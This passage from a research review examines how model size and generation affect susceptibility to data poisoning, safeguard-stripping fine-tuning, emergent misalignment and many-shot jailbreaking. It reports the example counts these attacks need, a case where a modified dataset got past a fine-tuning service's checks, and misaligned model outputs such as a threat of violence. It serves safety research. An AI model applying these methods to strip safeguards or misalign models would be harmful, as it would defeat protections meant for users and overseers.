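Their scores for alignment deterioration follow size much more closely. The correlation between the logarithm of the parameter count and the attack's effect, calculated from the published averages, is 0.77, against 0.48 for content injection. In all six families with more than one size, the largest model lost more quality than the smallest. In Qwen 2.5 the loss grew at every step, from 16.3 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 33.5 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2 it also grew, from 20.1 points at 2 billion to 24.9 at 9 billion, so Gemma 2 is not an exception for every kind of poisoning.

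This is good evidence for a size trend in one outcome, although a larger model may give better answers without poisoning, which leaves more room for them to get worse. The content injection averages are also noisy because each combines four names with very different results. For Llama 3.1 8B, the effect ranged from 0.8 points for one name to 47.0 for another.

### The ceiling problem

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how harmful a determined attacker could make a model. They ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions with added defences. For every attack but one, they tried 40 combinations of training settings. They then kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test by no more than a tenth.

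Every model ended above 0.74 on the 0-to-1 harmfulness scale that Bowen and colleagues used for dangerous requests. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended between 0.86 and 0.90, although they came from three developers and were released from 2023 to 2025. These scores have no useful relation to release date.

These experiments could hardly have shown a difference between models, because an attack strong enough to alter every model almost completely leaves them all with similar final scores. A model that needs 10 harmful examples and one that needs 1,000 will both score about 0.9 if the experiment uses 1,350, as most of these attacks did. The only way to tell them apart is to measure how many examples each needs to reach a given score.

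The same problem hid any difference between Wan and colleagues' two larger models. It may also explain why political bias showed a weaker trend with model size at high doses, since models close to the maximum have little room to differ.

The small differences in score that remain near the ceiling can also be misleading about which model is more susceptible. Averaged across the malicious attacks, the base version of Qwen3 scored 0.76 at 0.6 billion parameters and 0.84 at 8 billion. The two refused almost equally often, 12% and 10% of the time, and Hossain and colleagues found that the smaller model scored lower mainly because its harmful answers were less specific and convincing.

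The difference is about 0.03 for each unit of log *N*, half the coefficient that Bowen and colleagues found for dangerous requests. The experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, but some of the trend in the 24 models may come from better answers rather than weaker refusals.

A preliminary test of larger models produced scores similar to those of smaller ones. After LoRA fine-tuning on harmful examples, Qwen3 32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Llama 3 70B scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for its 8-billion-parameter version. With a different attack, Qwen3 32B scored 0.88 and the smaller Qwen3 model scored 0.89. The researchers take this as evidence that larger models are also vulnerable. The results give weaker support to the idea that vulnerability increases with size.

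Harm can keep rising with model size after compliance scores level off. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) estimated a model's dangerous capability by multiplying how often it complied with dangerous requests by how accurately it answered questions that test related knowledge. The difference between this product before and after removing the safeguards grew with model size across Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters.

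If every model goes from almost never complying to almost always complying, the gap roughly equals the model's accuracy. The gap would then widen with model size because larger models know more, even if every model took the same number of examples to corrupt. So the result is a reason to worry more about each successful attack on a larger model, but it does not show that such attacks are getting easier.

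Souly and colleagues narrowed down how much poisoned data it takes to create a backdoor in models they trained themselves, but nobody appears to have published comparable thresholds for several generations of released models.

### Newer releases of the same family

Fu and colleagues tested some successive model releases of nearly the same size, which allows a rough look at the trend across generations. Higher numbers mean a more effective attack.

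| Older and newer model | Content injection | Alignment deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B → Llama 3 8B | 66.9 → 42.5 | 20.2 → 29.1 |
| Llama 3 8B → Llama 3.1 8B | 42.5 → 18.4 | 29.1 → 28.7 |
| Qwen 2 7B → Qwen 2.5 7B | 52.0 → 31.0 | 28.9 → 27.6 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B → Qwen 2.5 14B | 81.9 → 78.3 | 28.7 → 30.9 |

The newer model resisted content injection better in all four comparisons. Alignment deterioration barely changed in three of them and was clearly worse in Llama 3 than in Llama 2, so whether newer releases withstand poisoning better depends on the behaviour the attacker wants. Domingues and colleagues found much larger improvements in recent Gemma and Qwen models, but they measured broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning, and those improvements may not carry over to an attack that directly targets refusals.

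### Closed models offered for fine-tuning

Evidence on closed models is older and leans the other way. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning could remove the safeguards of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and that newer models were more vulnerable in several cases. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, was much more susceptible than Gemini 1.5 Flash. Raising the share of harmful data from 2% to 100% increased harmfulness by around 50 percentage points in the older model but by only 10 to 20 in the newer one, probably because the newer one was already near the maximum at 2%. An experiment that used only harmful data would have missed much of the difference between them.

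These appear to be the latest published comparisons of their kind. They cover models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3 Haiku, which are well behind the best models of late 2026, so they don't show whether the companies have since reversed the trend.

More capable models can also be vulnerable to attacks that fail on weaker ones. Bowen and colleagues cite an experiment by Halawi and colleagues in which an attack called covert malicious fine-tuning worked on GPT-4 but failed on GPT-3.5, because the older model could not learn what the attack required. By the definition of cost to misalign, the attack had a sufficient dose only for GPT-4.

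Comparisons made through a paid service are also difficult because the company's own checks affect the outcome. When Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on dangerous requests, OpenAI's system blocked every poisoned version, so they could not compare the two models with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The checks were inconsistent, blocking GPT-4o mini even after training on the book passages alone but allowing versions of GPT-4o with almost the maximum political bias. A modified dataset later passed the checks, and GPT-4o trained on it refused only 4% of harmful requests.

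*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports a different outcome for the same version of GPT-4o mini. After fine-tuning on two ordinary instruction datasets through OpenAI's service in 2025, the model was safer on average than before, though the estimates varied widely. The job log also recorded a safety evaluation. The cause is uncertain because the datasets differ from those in the earlier experiment, but OpenAI may have strengthened the service's safeguards without changing the original model. If so, customers would find the model harder to misalign even though its weights were no more resistant.

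## Experiments on narrow fine-tuning that causes broad misalignment

Bowen and colleagues trained models on harmful examples and then tested for the same kind of harm. Emergent misalignment is harder to foresee because the bad behaviour appears on subjects that were not in the training data. It can also happen by accident. For example, a company might fine-tune a model for one job on flawed data, and the model might then give dangerous advice about other things.

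The effect became widely known through an experiment first reported in February 2025 and published in *Nature* in January 2026. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to eight unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The original GPT-4o never did. Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. The rate was about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1 and lower in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini than in GPT-4o, as the forecast would predict.

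Causing broad misalignment through narrow fine-tuning takes a larger share of bad examples than the poisoning attacks used. Betley and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI in which the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure code, whereas Bowen and colleagues used datasets with at most 2% harmful examples. An outsider who slips a few bad examples into someone else's data is therefore unlikely to cause broad misalignment this way, and the main risk comes from whoever supplies the whole dataset.

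### Insecure code in models of up to 671 billion parameters

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Joel Schreiber and Ariel Goldstein looked for broad misalignment in GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code, and fine-tuned matching copies on secure code to subtract the damage that any training on code does. They repeated this with a second random seed for all but one of the open models.

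Betley and colleagues picked their eight questions partly because the answers were interesting, and on 48 questions fixed in advance, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers was only 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein wrote 240 unfinished sentences about subjects such as deception, violence and power as a broader test, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. One sentence was about what the model would do to someone who had betrayed its trust. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship after training on secure code, but that it would hunt the person down with a gun after training on insecure code.

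The table shows how much lower the insecure-code copy scored than the secure-code copy. Negative numbers mean that it scored higher.

| Open model | Parameters | First run | Second run | Significant increases in misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29 | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 | 2 |
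| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 70 billion | 0.33 | −0.37 | 0 |
| Qwen3-30B Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 30 billion | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | −1.46 | −0.48 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 0.07 | not available | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8 billion | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0 |
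| Qwen3-4B Instruct | 4 billion | −0.28 | 0.28 | 0 |

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned in both runs. GPT-4o also became significantly more misaligned, with a gap of 2.38 points. Across all 13 models, the published correlation between model size and the gap is 0.67 (p = 0.012).

Most of that correlation comes from the four models with roughly 200 billion parameters or more. Recalculating it from the published averages gives 0.75 to 0.79 for all 13 models, somewhat above the published figure, but only about 0.3 for the nine smaller ones, which could easily occur by chance with so few models. Two of the four large models are also versions of the same DeepSeek model, so they are not really separate evidence. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the largest models, or differences between model families, may be driving the result.

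The comparison within Qwen3 is more convincing, because it depends on neither DeepSeek nor GPT-4o. For the versions trained as assistants, the average gap was 0.0 at 4 billion parameters, 0.27 at 30 billion and 1.12 at 235 billion. In Llama, the gap grew from 0.07 in the base model with 8 billion parameters to 1.53 in the one with 70 billion, but it stayed close to zero in both Instruct models.

### How large the large models are

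OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) inferred the figure of 200 billion parameters from the model's price and speed. At the time, OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o and $60 for the original GPT-4. GPT-4o generated 100 to 150 tokens per second, compared with at most about 55 for GPT-4 Turbo. Erdil concluded that GPT-4o was about an eighth the size of GPT-4, which he put at 1.8 trillion parameters, and warned that the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 2.

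GPT-4o may have anywhere from 100 billion to 400 billion parameters. A size of 400 billion would fit the idea that consistent misalignment begins above 200 billion, but if GPT-4o has only 100 billion, it is smaller than GPT-OSS-120B, which showed no effect, and there would be no clean threshold.

Even the published sizes depend on which parameters are counted. Schreiber and Goldstein count all of them, but DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3.1 uses about 37 billion and Qwen3-235B about 22 billion. By parameters used per token, the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models are the largest open models in the table, and one of them showed no effect.

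### Medical advice and the starting level of alignment

When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 open models became significantly more misaligned, and the correlation with model size rose to 0.90. This supports the forecast less strongly than it appears to, because some of the test sentences concern human safety and welfare, which is close to what the models learned from the medical data. Part of this misalignment would not count as emergent under the strict definition that Domingues and colleagues use.

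A separate test measured truthfulness, which is further from the training data. Seven of the 12 models became less truthful, and the correlation with size was 0.72. That is still a substantial trend, but it depends on the same few large models.

Models that began with better alignment scores also lost more when fine-tuned on insecure code (r = −0.60, p = 0.002), even after allowing for size. But the starting score did not predict the gap between the insecure-code and secure-code copies (r = −0.15, p = 0.50). Better-aligned models seem to lose more under any fine-tuning, perhaps simply because they have further to fall, and the insecure code adds about the same amount of harm whatever the starting score. The first correlation is therefore less discouraging than it would be on its own for developers who hope that better safety training will protect the next model.

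Good behaviour before fine-tuning does not prevent the effect either. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment by Tice and colleagues with four kinds of pretraining data. Models pretrained on each kind became broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including those that had misbehaved least before it.

### Stopping the training early

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the models that became misaligned had first learned most of the insecure-coding skill. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model throughout the 40 or so training steps and looked for the last copy whose alignment did not differ significantly from that of the matching model trained on secure code. In the seven runs where misalignment appeared, that copy had learned 93% of the skill on average. It had learned at least 90% in five of those runs, and 75% and 87%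 in the other two.

OpenAI's fine-tuning service didn't provide copies of the model from partway through training, so the GPT-4o experiment used a learning rate 0.03 times the default. The gap in alignment fell from 2.38 points to 0.56, a reduction of 76.5%, and the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task.

The saved copies also give a rough idea of how many examples it takes to misalign each model, because each step used 128 examples. The last safe copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 came after about 1,000 examples in both runs. For Qwen3-235B it came after about 1,500 in one run and 3,100 in the other, for Llama 3.1 70B after 3,600, and for Qwen3-30B Base after 4,100. The models that never became misaligned would need more than the 5,400 examples available, if they can be misaligned this way at all. This ordering fits the forecast, except that DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, which is as large as any model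 in the experiment, stayed safe for about 4,600 examples. The learning rate also differed between models, so the example counts are not directly comparable.

Betley and colleagues doubt that early stopping would solve the problem. They trained one version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on secure code and another on insecure code, and checked both every 10 steps. The two versions began to differ in alignment after about 40 steps, but the model's skill at the coding task continued to improve. Stopping at 40 steps would therefore have left it less skilled at the task.

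Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment usually grew as the model fitted its training data better (that is, as training loss fell). They tried several schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate while training a model on risky financial advice. None produced a clearly better-aligned model that fitted the data equally well.

The results for advice are consistent. In the medical experiment, Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment appeared on their main test when models had done only 39% of the learning on average, and no model could reach 90% without it. Early stopping seems to work best when the training task is very different from the harmful behaviour, as with code, but even then it may only suppress the behaviour. When prompts told the models to be malicious or evil, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave almost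 as many misaligned answers as the fully trained one, while the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved more like its secure-code counterpart under the evil prompt. Early stopping also doesn't protect against an attacker, who can keep training.

### Eight open models and thirteen datasets

Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between model size and emergent misalignment in eight open models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. Their benchmark, EMERGE, averages results over 13 fine-tuning datasets, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein used two. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained the models on the same prompts with harmless answers, which produced almost no misalignment. The harmful answers therefore caused the misalignment, not the prompts or fine-tuning itself.

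The most susceptible model was Ministral-3-14B, which scored 0.565 on the scale where 1 is the worst possible change. Llama 3.3 70B came second at 0.306, and four older Gemma and Qwen models scored between 0.197 and 0.236. The correlation between size and score, calculated from the published scores, is close to zero (between −0.15 and −0.06). Some of Ministral's score may reflect a loss of competence, since its results on ordinary capability tests fell by 6.7 percentage points. But even without Ministral, scores do not rise steadily with size, because the two newest models, with 27 billion and 31 billion parameters, scored lowest.

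Of those two low scores, Gemma 4 31B's is more trustworthy than Qwen3.8-27B's. Gemma scored 0.079 overall, mostly because of deception, at 0.425, and no other behaviour scored above 0.07. Fine-tuning clearly had an effect on Gemma, but a narrow one. Qwen barely changed, with its rate of misaligned answers going from 13.5% to 13.7%. Its training converged and the LoRA add-on was active during testing, but LoRA's limited reach in this model's architecture may explain the result better than robustness does. Full fine-tuning would settle which explanation is right.

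Schreiber and Goldstein found no emergent misalignment in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct after fine-tuning it on insecure code, but it was the second most susceptible model in the experiment by Domingues and colleagues. The difference comes at least partly from the data. When Domingues and colleagues asked the eight original questions, models fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0% of the time on average, which matches Schreiber and Goldstein's finding of no consistent effect in models of this size. Other datasets had much stronger effects.

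### Response length and the format of the examples

If small details of the training data can change the outcome this much, they might also explain the effect itself. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on sound advice, then on risky advice again. The first stage made the model broadly misaligned. Just 40 examples of sound advice seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back.

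The apparent cure depended on response length. The sound answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. Rao and colleagues conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier work claimed. Their results support a narrower conclusion, since they reproduced the original misalignment and length explained only the fast and lasting recovery. They also used only one model, so the experiment cannot show whether length distorts comparisons between model sizes. It could if one dataset had longer answers than another, or if models differed in how much they responded to length.

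The format of the training data has a more direct effect on misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote training data without changing its content, for instance by turning bad medical advice into computer functions that return the same advice. Data written as code produced 52.5% less misalignment on average than the same content written as advice. Fine-tuned models also misbehaved more on prompts that the original model represented internally as similar to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between a prompt's distance from that data and misbehaviour. The six models tested had 14 billion to 32 billion parameters.

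Betley and colleagues found that asking for answers in a Python template raised the rate of misaligned answers in every model trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected when asked ordinary questions. A smaller model may therefore learn the bad behaviour but show it only in situations that resemble its training. Harmful examples in a prompt can also produce emergent misalignment without any fine-tuning. As with fine-tuning, harmful medical advice produces it more effectively than insecure code does.

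This suggests another explanation for the insecure code results. A very large model may be better at connecting flawed code with ordinary questions about life and power, because larger models generalise further from their examples. Medical advice resembles those questions, so even small models can make the connection. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by comparing code and advice versions of the same data in models above and below 200 billion parameters.

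### A possible threshold near 200 billion parameters

Betley and colleagues summarise work by Turner and colleagues, who fine-tuned smaller Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, on harmful advice. Misalignment increased with size except in Gemma. *The Devil in the Details* (Dickson, 2025) tested models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters and found a correlation of −0.63.

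Schreiber and Goldstein say that Dickson's metric runs in the opposite direction to theirs, so they interpret his correlation as larger models being *less* misaligned. Even if they are right, the evidence is weak, because the p-value was 0.07 and, by their account, the test had only a 49% chance of detecting a real relation.

| Comparison | Sizes | Relation between size and misalignment |
|---|---|---|
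| Turner and colleagues, harmful advice | 0.5–32 billion | Rises, except in Gemma |
| Dickson | 1–32 billion | Possibly falls; not significant |
| Eight open models, 13 datasets | 4–70 billion | None |
| Nine smaller models, insecure code | 4–120 billion | Weak rise; could be chance |
| Thirteen models, insecure code | 4–671 billion | Rises (r = 0.67) |
| Twelve models, medical advice | 4–671 billion | Rises (r = 0.90) |

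Much of the disagreement disappears when the results are separated by model size. Comparisons of models below about 70 billion parameters, across several families, show little or no trend. The clear trends in the last two rows come from data that includes much larger models. Domingues and colleagues tested nothing above 70 billion parameters, so their results cannot rule out a rise above that size.

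Not all the results agree, though. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an experiment by Chua and colleagues in which medical data misaligned Qwen3-32B about 42% of the time and the 8-billion-parameter version 0% to 9% of the time. Domingues and colleagues tested models of the same sizes from the same series and found the smaller one slightly more susceptible. The two experiments used different datasets and questions, which seem to matter more here than a fourfold difference in size.

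In a related experiment, *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) repeatedly trained Qwen3 models on their own outputs, using a fixed cue word as extra context for harmful prompts. Here too, the increase in misaligned answers grew steadily with model size, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. The smallest models complied more often to begin with, which left less room for an increase, and the experiment measured answers to harmful requests rather than behaviour on unrelated subjects. It therefore adds only a little to the evidence that emergent misalignment increases with model size.

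A strict threshold for emergent misalignment at 200 billion parameters looks doubtful. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment from insecure code in a 32-billion-parameter model, and fine-tuning on medical advice affected every open model that Schreiber and Goldstein tried, down to 4 billion parameters. How reliably insecure code affects answers to ordinary questions might change near 200 billion, but the location of any such change is uncertain because the experiment included no model between GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4o, whose true size is unknown. Distinguishing a threshold from a gradual rise would require testing several sizes from one model family, including some between 100 billion and 250 billion parameters.

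### What each possibility means for the next frontier model

If models become more susceptible when they pass a certain size, that increase happens only once. Frontier models may already have passed that size, because Erdil expected most of the generation after GPT-4o to have more than the 1.8 trillion parameters he attributed to GPT-4. In that case, the next frontier model would also be susceptible, but not necessarily more so than the last one. The threshold would matter more for cheaper models, which could cross it as developers make them larger.

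A gradual rise would support the forecast but would be hard to see from one release to the next. A straight line fitted to the 13 averages for insecure code rises by about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase in parameters, or 0.4 for each doubling. The two runs of DeepSeek-V3.1 differed by 1.4 points, so an evaluator who fine-tuned a model and a successor twice its size, once each, could easily misjudge which was more susceptible.

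A new generation of models can also be smaller than the last. If Erdil's estimates are right, GPT-4o is about an eighth of the size of GPT-4, so it would be harder to misalign if size were the only factor.

If size has no effect, the next model's susceptibility depends on its training and architecture. Susceptibility rose sharply from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 but fell sharply from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4. Post-training alone does not explain such differences, since Betley and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in a base model. Safety training may still reduce susceptibility, because Wang and colleagues found a stronger effect in models trained only to be helpful than in models with safety training.

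The size trend for insecure code seems real enough to take seriously in very large models, but too uncertain to predict how a particular release will behave. A company choosing between two models to fine-tune would learn more from testing both on its own data than from comparing their parameter counts. The test should compare each fine-tuned model with a copy of the same original model trained on harmless answers of similar length, and include some questions in the same format as the training data.

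## Experiments with long prompts

A long prompt can misalign a model through in-context learning, without changing its weights. A model trained to predict text learns to pick up whatever pattern the earlier text follows, because this improves its predictions. Many-shot jailbreaking uses the same process by filling the prompt with harmful examples, and the model's safety training has to outweigh the evidence from all of them. A model that learns more from each useful example may therefore also learn more from each harmful one.

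### The many-shot power law

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) reports the fullest measurements, using up to 256 examples of harmful compliance in a single prompt. Against Claude 2.0, which Anthropic released in 2023, five examples had no effect and 256 worked consistently. On yes-or-no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy, about 128 examples were enough for Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B.

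Counting successes reveals little while an attack still fails nearly every time, so the researchers also measured the probability *p* that a model assigned to a harmful reply. Let *L* be the negative log-probability, −ln *p*. It is 4.6 when the reply has a 1% chance, 0.69 when it has a 50% chance, and 0 when it is certain. As the number of examples *n* grew, *L* fell along a power law:

*L*(*n*) = *C* · *n*^(−*a*)

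*C* is the starting level, and the exponent *a* measures how fast the model learns from the examples. (The full version adds a constant, which sets a floor that *L* cannot fall below.) To find how many examples bring *L* down to a target *T*, set the two equal and solve:

*C* · *n*^(−*a*) = *T*, so *n*^*a* = *C*/*T*, and *n* = (*C*/*T*)^(1/*a*)

Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training raised *C* but did not reduce *a*. Doubling *C* multiplies the number of examples needed by 2^(1/*a*), which is 4 when *a* is 0.5 but only 2 when *a* is 1. Here is an invented case in which *C* starts at 7 and the attacker wants a harmful reply about half the time (*T* = 0.7):

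| | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples needed before safety training (*C* = 7) | 100 | 10 |
| Examples needed after it (*C* = 14) | 400 | 20 |

The same safety training raises the number of examples an attacker needs by 300 for the slower learner and by 10 for the faster one. If in-context learning gets faster from one model to the next, equally strong safety training will protect each new model less.

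### Model size and the exponent

Anil and colleagues found that larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had larger exponents and tended to need fewer examples. This supports the forecast fairly directly, because it concerns how many examples it takes to misalign a model and not just the effect of a fixed number. But the published chart labels the models only from "tiny" to "huge", so outsiders cannot work out how much the exponent rises for each tenfold increase in parameters.

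Anthropic's summary of the research, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), suggests that larger models are more vulnerable because they tend to be better at in-context learning. But an appendix to the paper shows that larger models don't learn faster from every kind of example. In an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, the exponent did not depend on size for two ordinary benchmarks, one of truthfulness and one of school mathematics. Larger models still reached a given score with fewer examples, but only because they started closer to it. The formula that fitted those benchmarks did not fit the results on the psychopathy questions.

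Canale compares the many-shot result with other work on jailbreaks, including a study that found no relation between size and robustness within model families of 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Canale also points out that a power law in *n* describes the effect of the attacker's effort, not of model size. It would be compatible with larger models being more vulnerable, less vulnerable or no different.

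### Whether safety training can stop the learning

Anil and colleagues also trained models on harmless replies to the attack itself, using prompts with up to 10 examples, and then tested them with up to 30. *C* again rose and *a* hardly moved, with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. After this kind of training, the attack needs more examples but still works in a long enough prompt.

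In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery got a better result with Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned it on about 4,000 conversations, including attacks with dozens of examples, and also tested stripping out the markers that separate a user's text from the assistant's. With both defences, extra examples no longer made the harmful reply more likely on three of four test sets. On the fourth they still did, and the researchers projected that the attack would start to work at around 256 examples, which would need about four times the context window they used.

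The two results may be compatible, because fine-tuning may flatten the curve only over the prompt lengths it includes. Ackerman and Panickssery tested at most 48 examples, a length their training had covered, while Anil and colleagues tested prompts up to three times as long as those in training. A test on a larger model with several hundred examples would help settle the question.

The power law may also be the wrong curve. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, treat the model as if it were weighing two explanations of the text so far, such as a harmful assistant and a safe one. In a simplified form of their law, each example multiplies the odds of the harmful explanation by a constant *b*:

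odds after *n* examples = starting odds × *b*^*n*

If each example doubles the odds, an attacker needs only about 10 more examples to offset safety training that cuts the starting odds by a factor of 1,000, because 2^10 is 1,024. Safety training therefore only adds to the number of examples needed, whereas under the power law it multiplies that number. The two laws fitted about equally well on seven Llama and Gemma models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, so the data don't show which gives the better forecast.

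By either account, safety training mostly changes how likely a model is to behave harmfully before it sees any examples in the prompt. Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. The tuned version started with a lower probability of harmful behaviour, but enough examples still brought the behaviour back. In toy models with up to 114 million parameters, larger models needed more fine-tuning to change this starting probability. If that held at scale, large models would be harder to make safe through fine-tuning, but the toy models were trained on artificial sequences, not human language.

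### Newer models in long contexts

Nobody appears to have published many-shot exponents by model size for the frontier models of 2025 or 2026. More recent tests show that length can still weaken safeguards, though they don't isolate the effect of harmful examples. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports tests of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, on 100 harmful requests in contexts of up to 64,000 tokens. Both models stayed fairly safe when the request was stated explicitly, but were less safe when they had to piece it together from fragments. Safety generally fell further as the context grew.

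A model's answers can also become less safe as a conversation continues. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that a safe first answer did not reliably predict safe later answers, although the experiment covered only two harmful requests. A developer that tests only single questions could miss both problems.

### Emergent misalignment within a prompt

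Many-shot jailbreaking is usually used to get a harmful answer to a harmful request, but examples in a prompt can also cause emergent misalignment, as narrow fine-tuning does. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Afonin and colleagues ran the first experiments and found rates of emergent misalignment of 2% to 17% with examples from medicine and security, and zero with insecure code. They attribute the effect to a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that instructing models to prioritise the context made the effect stronger.

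In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether harmful text alone causes the misalignment. They gave models eight pieces of reckless advice or eight false claims, presented in identical wording either as an assistant's earlier behaviour or as documents to consult. They then asked up to 64 questions, most of them on other topics. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

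| Model and subject of the examples | As behaviour | As documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, finance | 30.6% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, extreme sports | 32.3% | 0.8% |
| Grok 4.1, finance | 10.9% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.1, false beliefs | 12.5% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.5, finance | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Kimi K2.5, false beliefs | 6.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5, finance and false beliefs | 0.0% | 0.0% |

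The Gemini result is solid. It held in all ten sets of examples for each subject and barely changed when the researchers kept only the 35 questions least related to money, danger, health and crime. Human raters who didn't know which condition an answer came from found the same gap. Harmless advice presented as behaviour to continue produced no misalignment, so the effect requires both harmful content and a cue to continue it.

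The zeros in the last row are weaker evidence, because they come from a quick screen of 32 answers per condition. Even if the answers were independent, a true rate as high as 9% could produce no misaligned answers in 32. Still, these models are clearly less susceptible than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave misaligned answers 41% of the time in the same screen with finance examples.

These differences don't seem to follow model size. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5 at 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters with eight examples, and only the smallest model gave any misaligned answers when the examples appeared as behaviour (2.7% for finance). Increasing the number of examples to as many as 128 did not produce a consistent effect in the open Qwen and Mistral models, most of which refused or became incoherent.

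More examples didn't always help the attack on Gemini. With finance examples, the misalignment rate was about 40% for two to eight examples, 27% for 16 and 8% for 64, as refusals became more common. The many-shot power law predicts the opposite. Liu and colleagues used only one set of examples for this test, so the particular examples may explain some of the fall. Still, the result shows that the power law for direct jailbreaks need not apply to emergent misalignment. An evaluator who tried only 64 examples would have badly underestimated the risk.

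The source of the text affects some models' behavior. When the researchers explicitly asked for the pattern to continue, Gemini's misalignment rate was 52% if the harmful finance text appeared as an assistant's earlier replies and 45% if it appeared as output from a software tool. Grok's rate fell from 35% to 1% when the text came from a tool. This is relevant to agents, which read a lot of unvetted text.

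A simple safeguard also reduced misalignment. When a higher-priority system message told Gemini to treat the text as untrusted evidence, the misalignment rate fell from between 40% and 56% to zero in each of four combinations of attack and subject, with 105 answers per combination. The attacks were fixed in advance, so an attacker who could adapt to the message might do better.

### Longer windows against better monitoring

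At the start of 2023, context windows held about 4,000 tokens. By April 2024, according to Anthropic, some held a million or more. At roughly 250 tokens per example, a million-token window fits 4,000 examples, compared with 16 at the start of 2023.

A longer window lets the attacker include more examples and so move further along the same curve. To keep a many-shot attack just out of reach, the developer needs *C* = *T* · *n*^*a*, where *n* is now the number of examples that fit. When the window grows 250-fold, *C* has to rise about 16-fold if *a* is 0.5 and 250-fold if *a* is 1, so a longer window helps the attacker more when the exponent is larger. It makes no difference once the attack fits. A million tokens is far more than anyone needed against Claude 2.0, so further growth matters mainly for models whose safety training has raised the threshold to thousands of examples.

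Token prices matter even less. The longest prompts Anil and colleagues used were nearly 70,000 tokens, which would cost about 21 cents at an illustrative price of $3 per million tokens. Cheaper tokens save the attacker very little, and they also make it cheaper for the developer to check every prompt.

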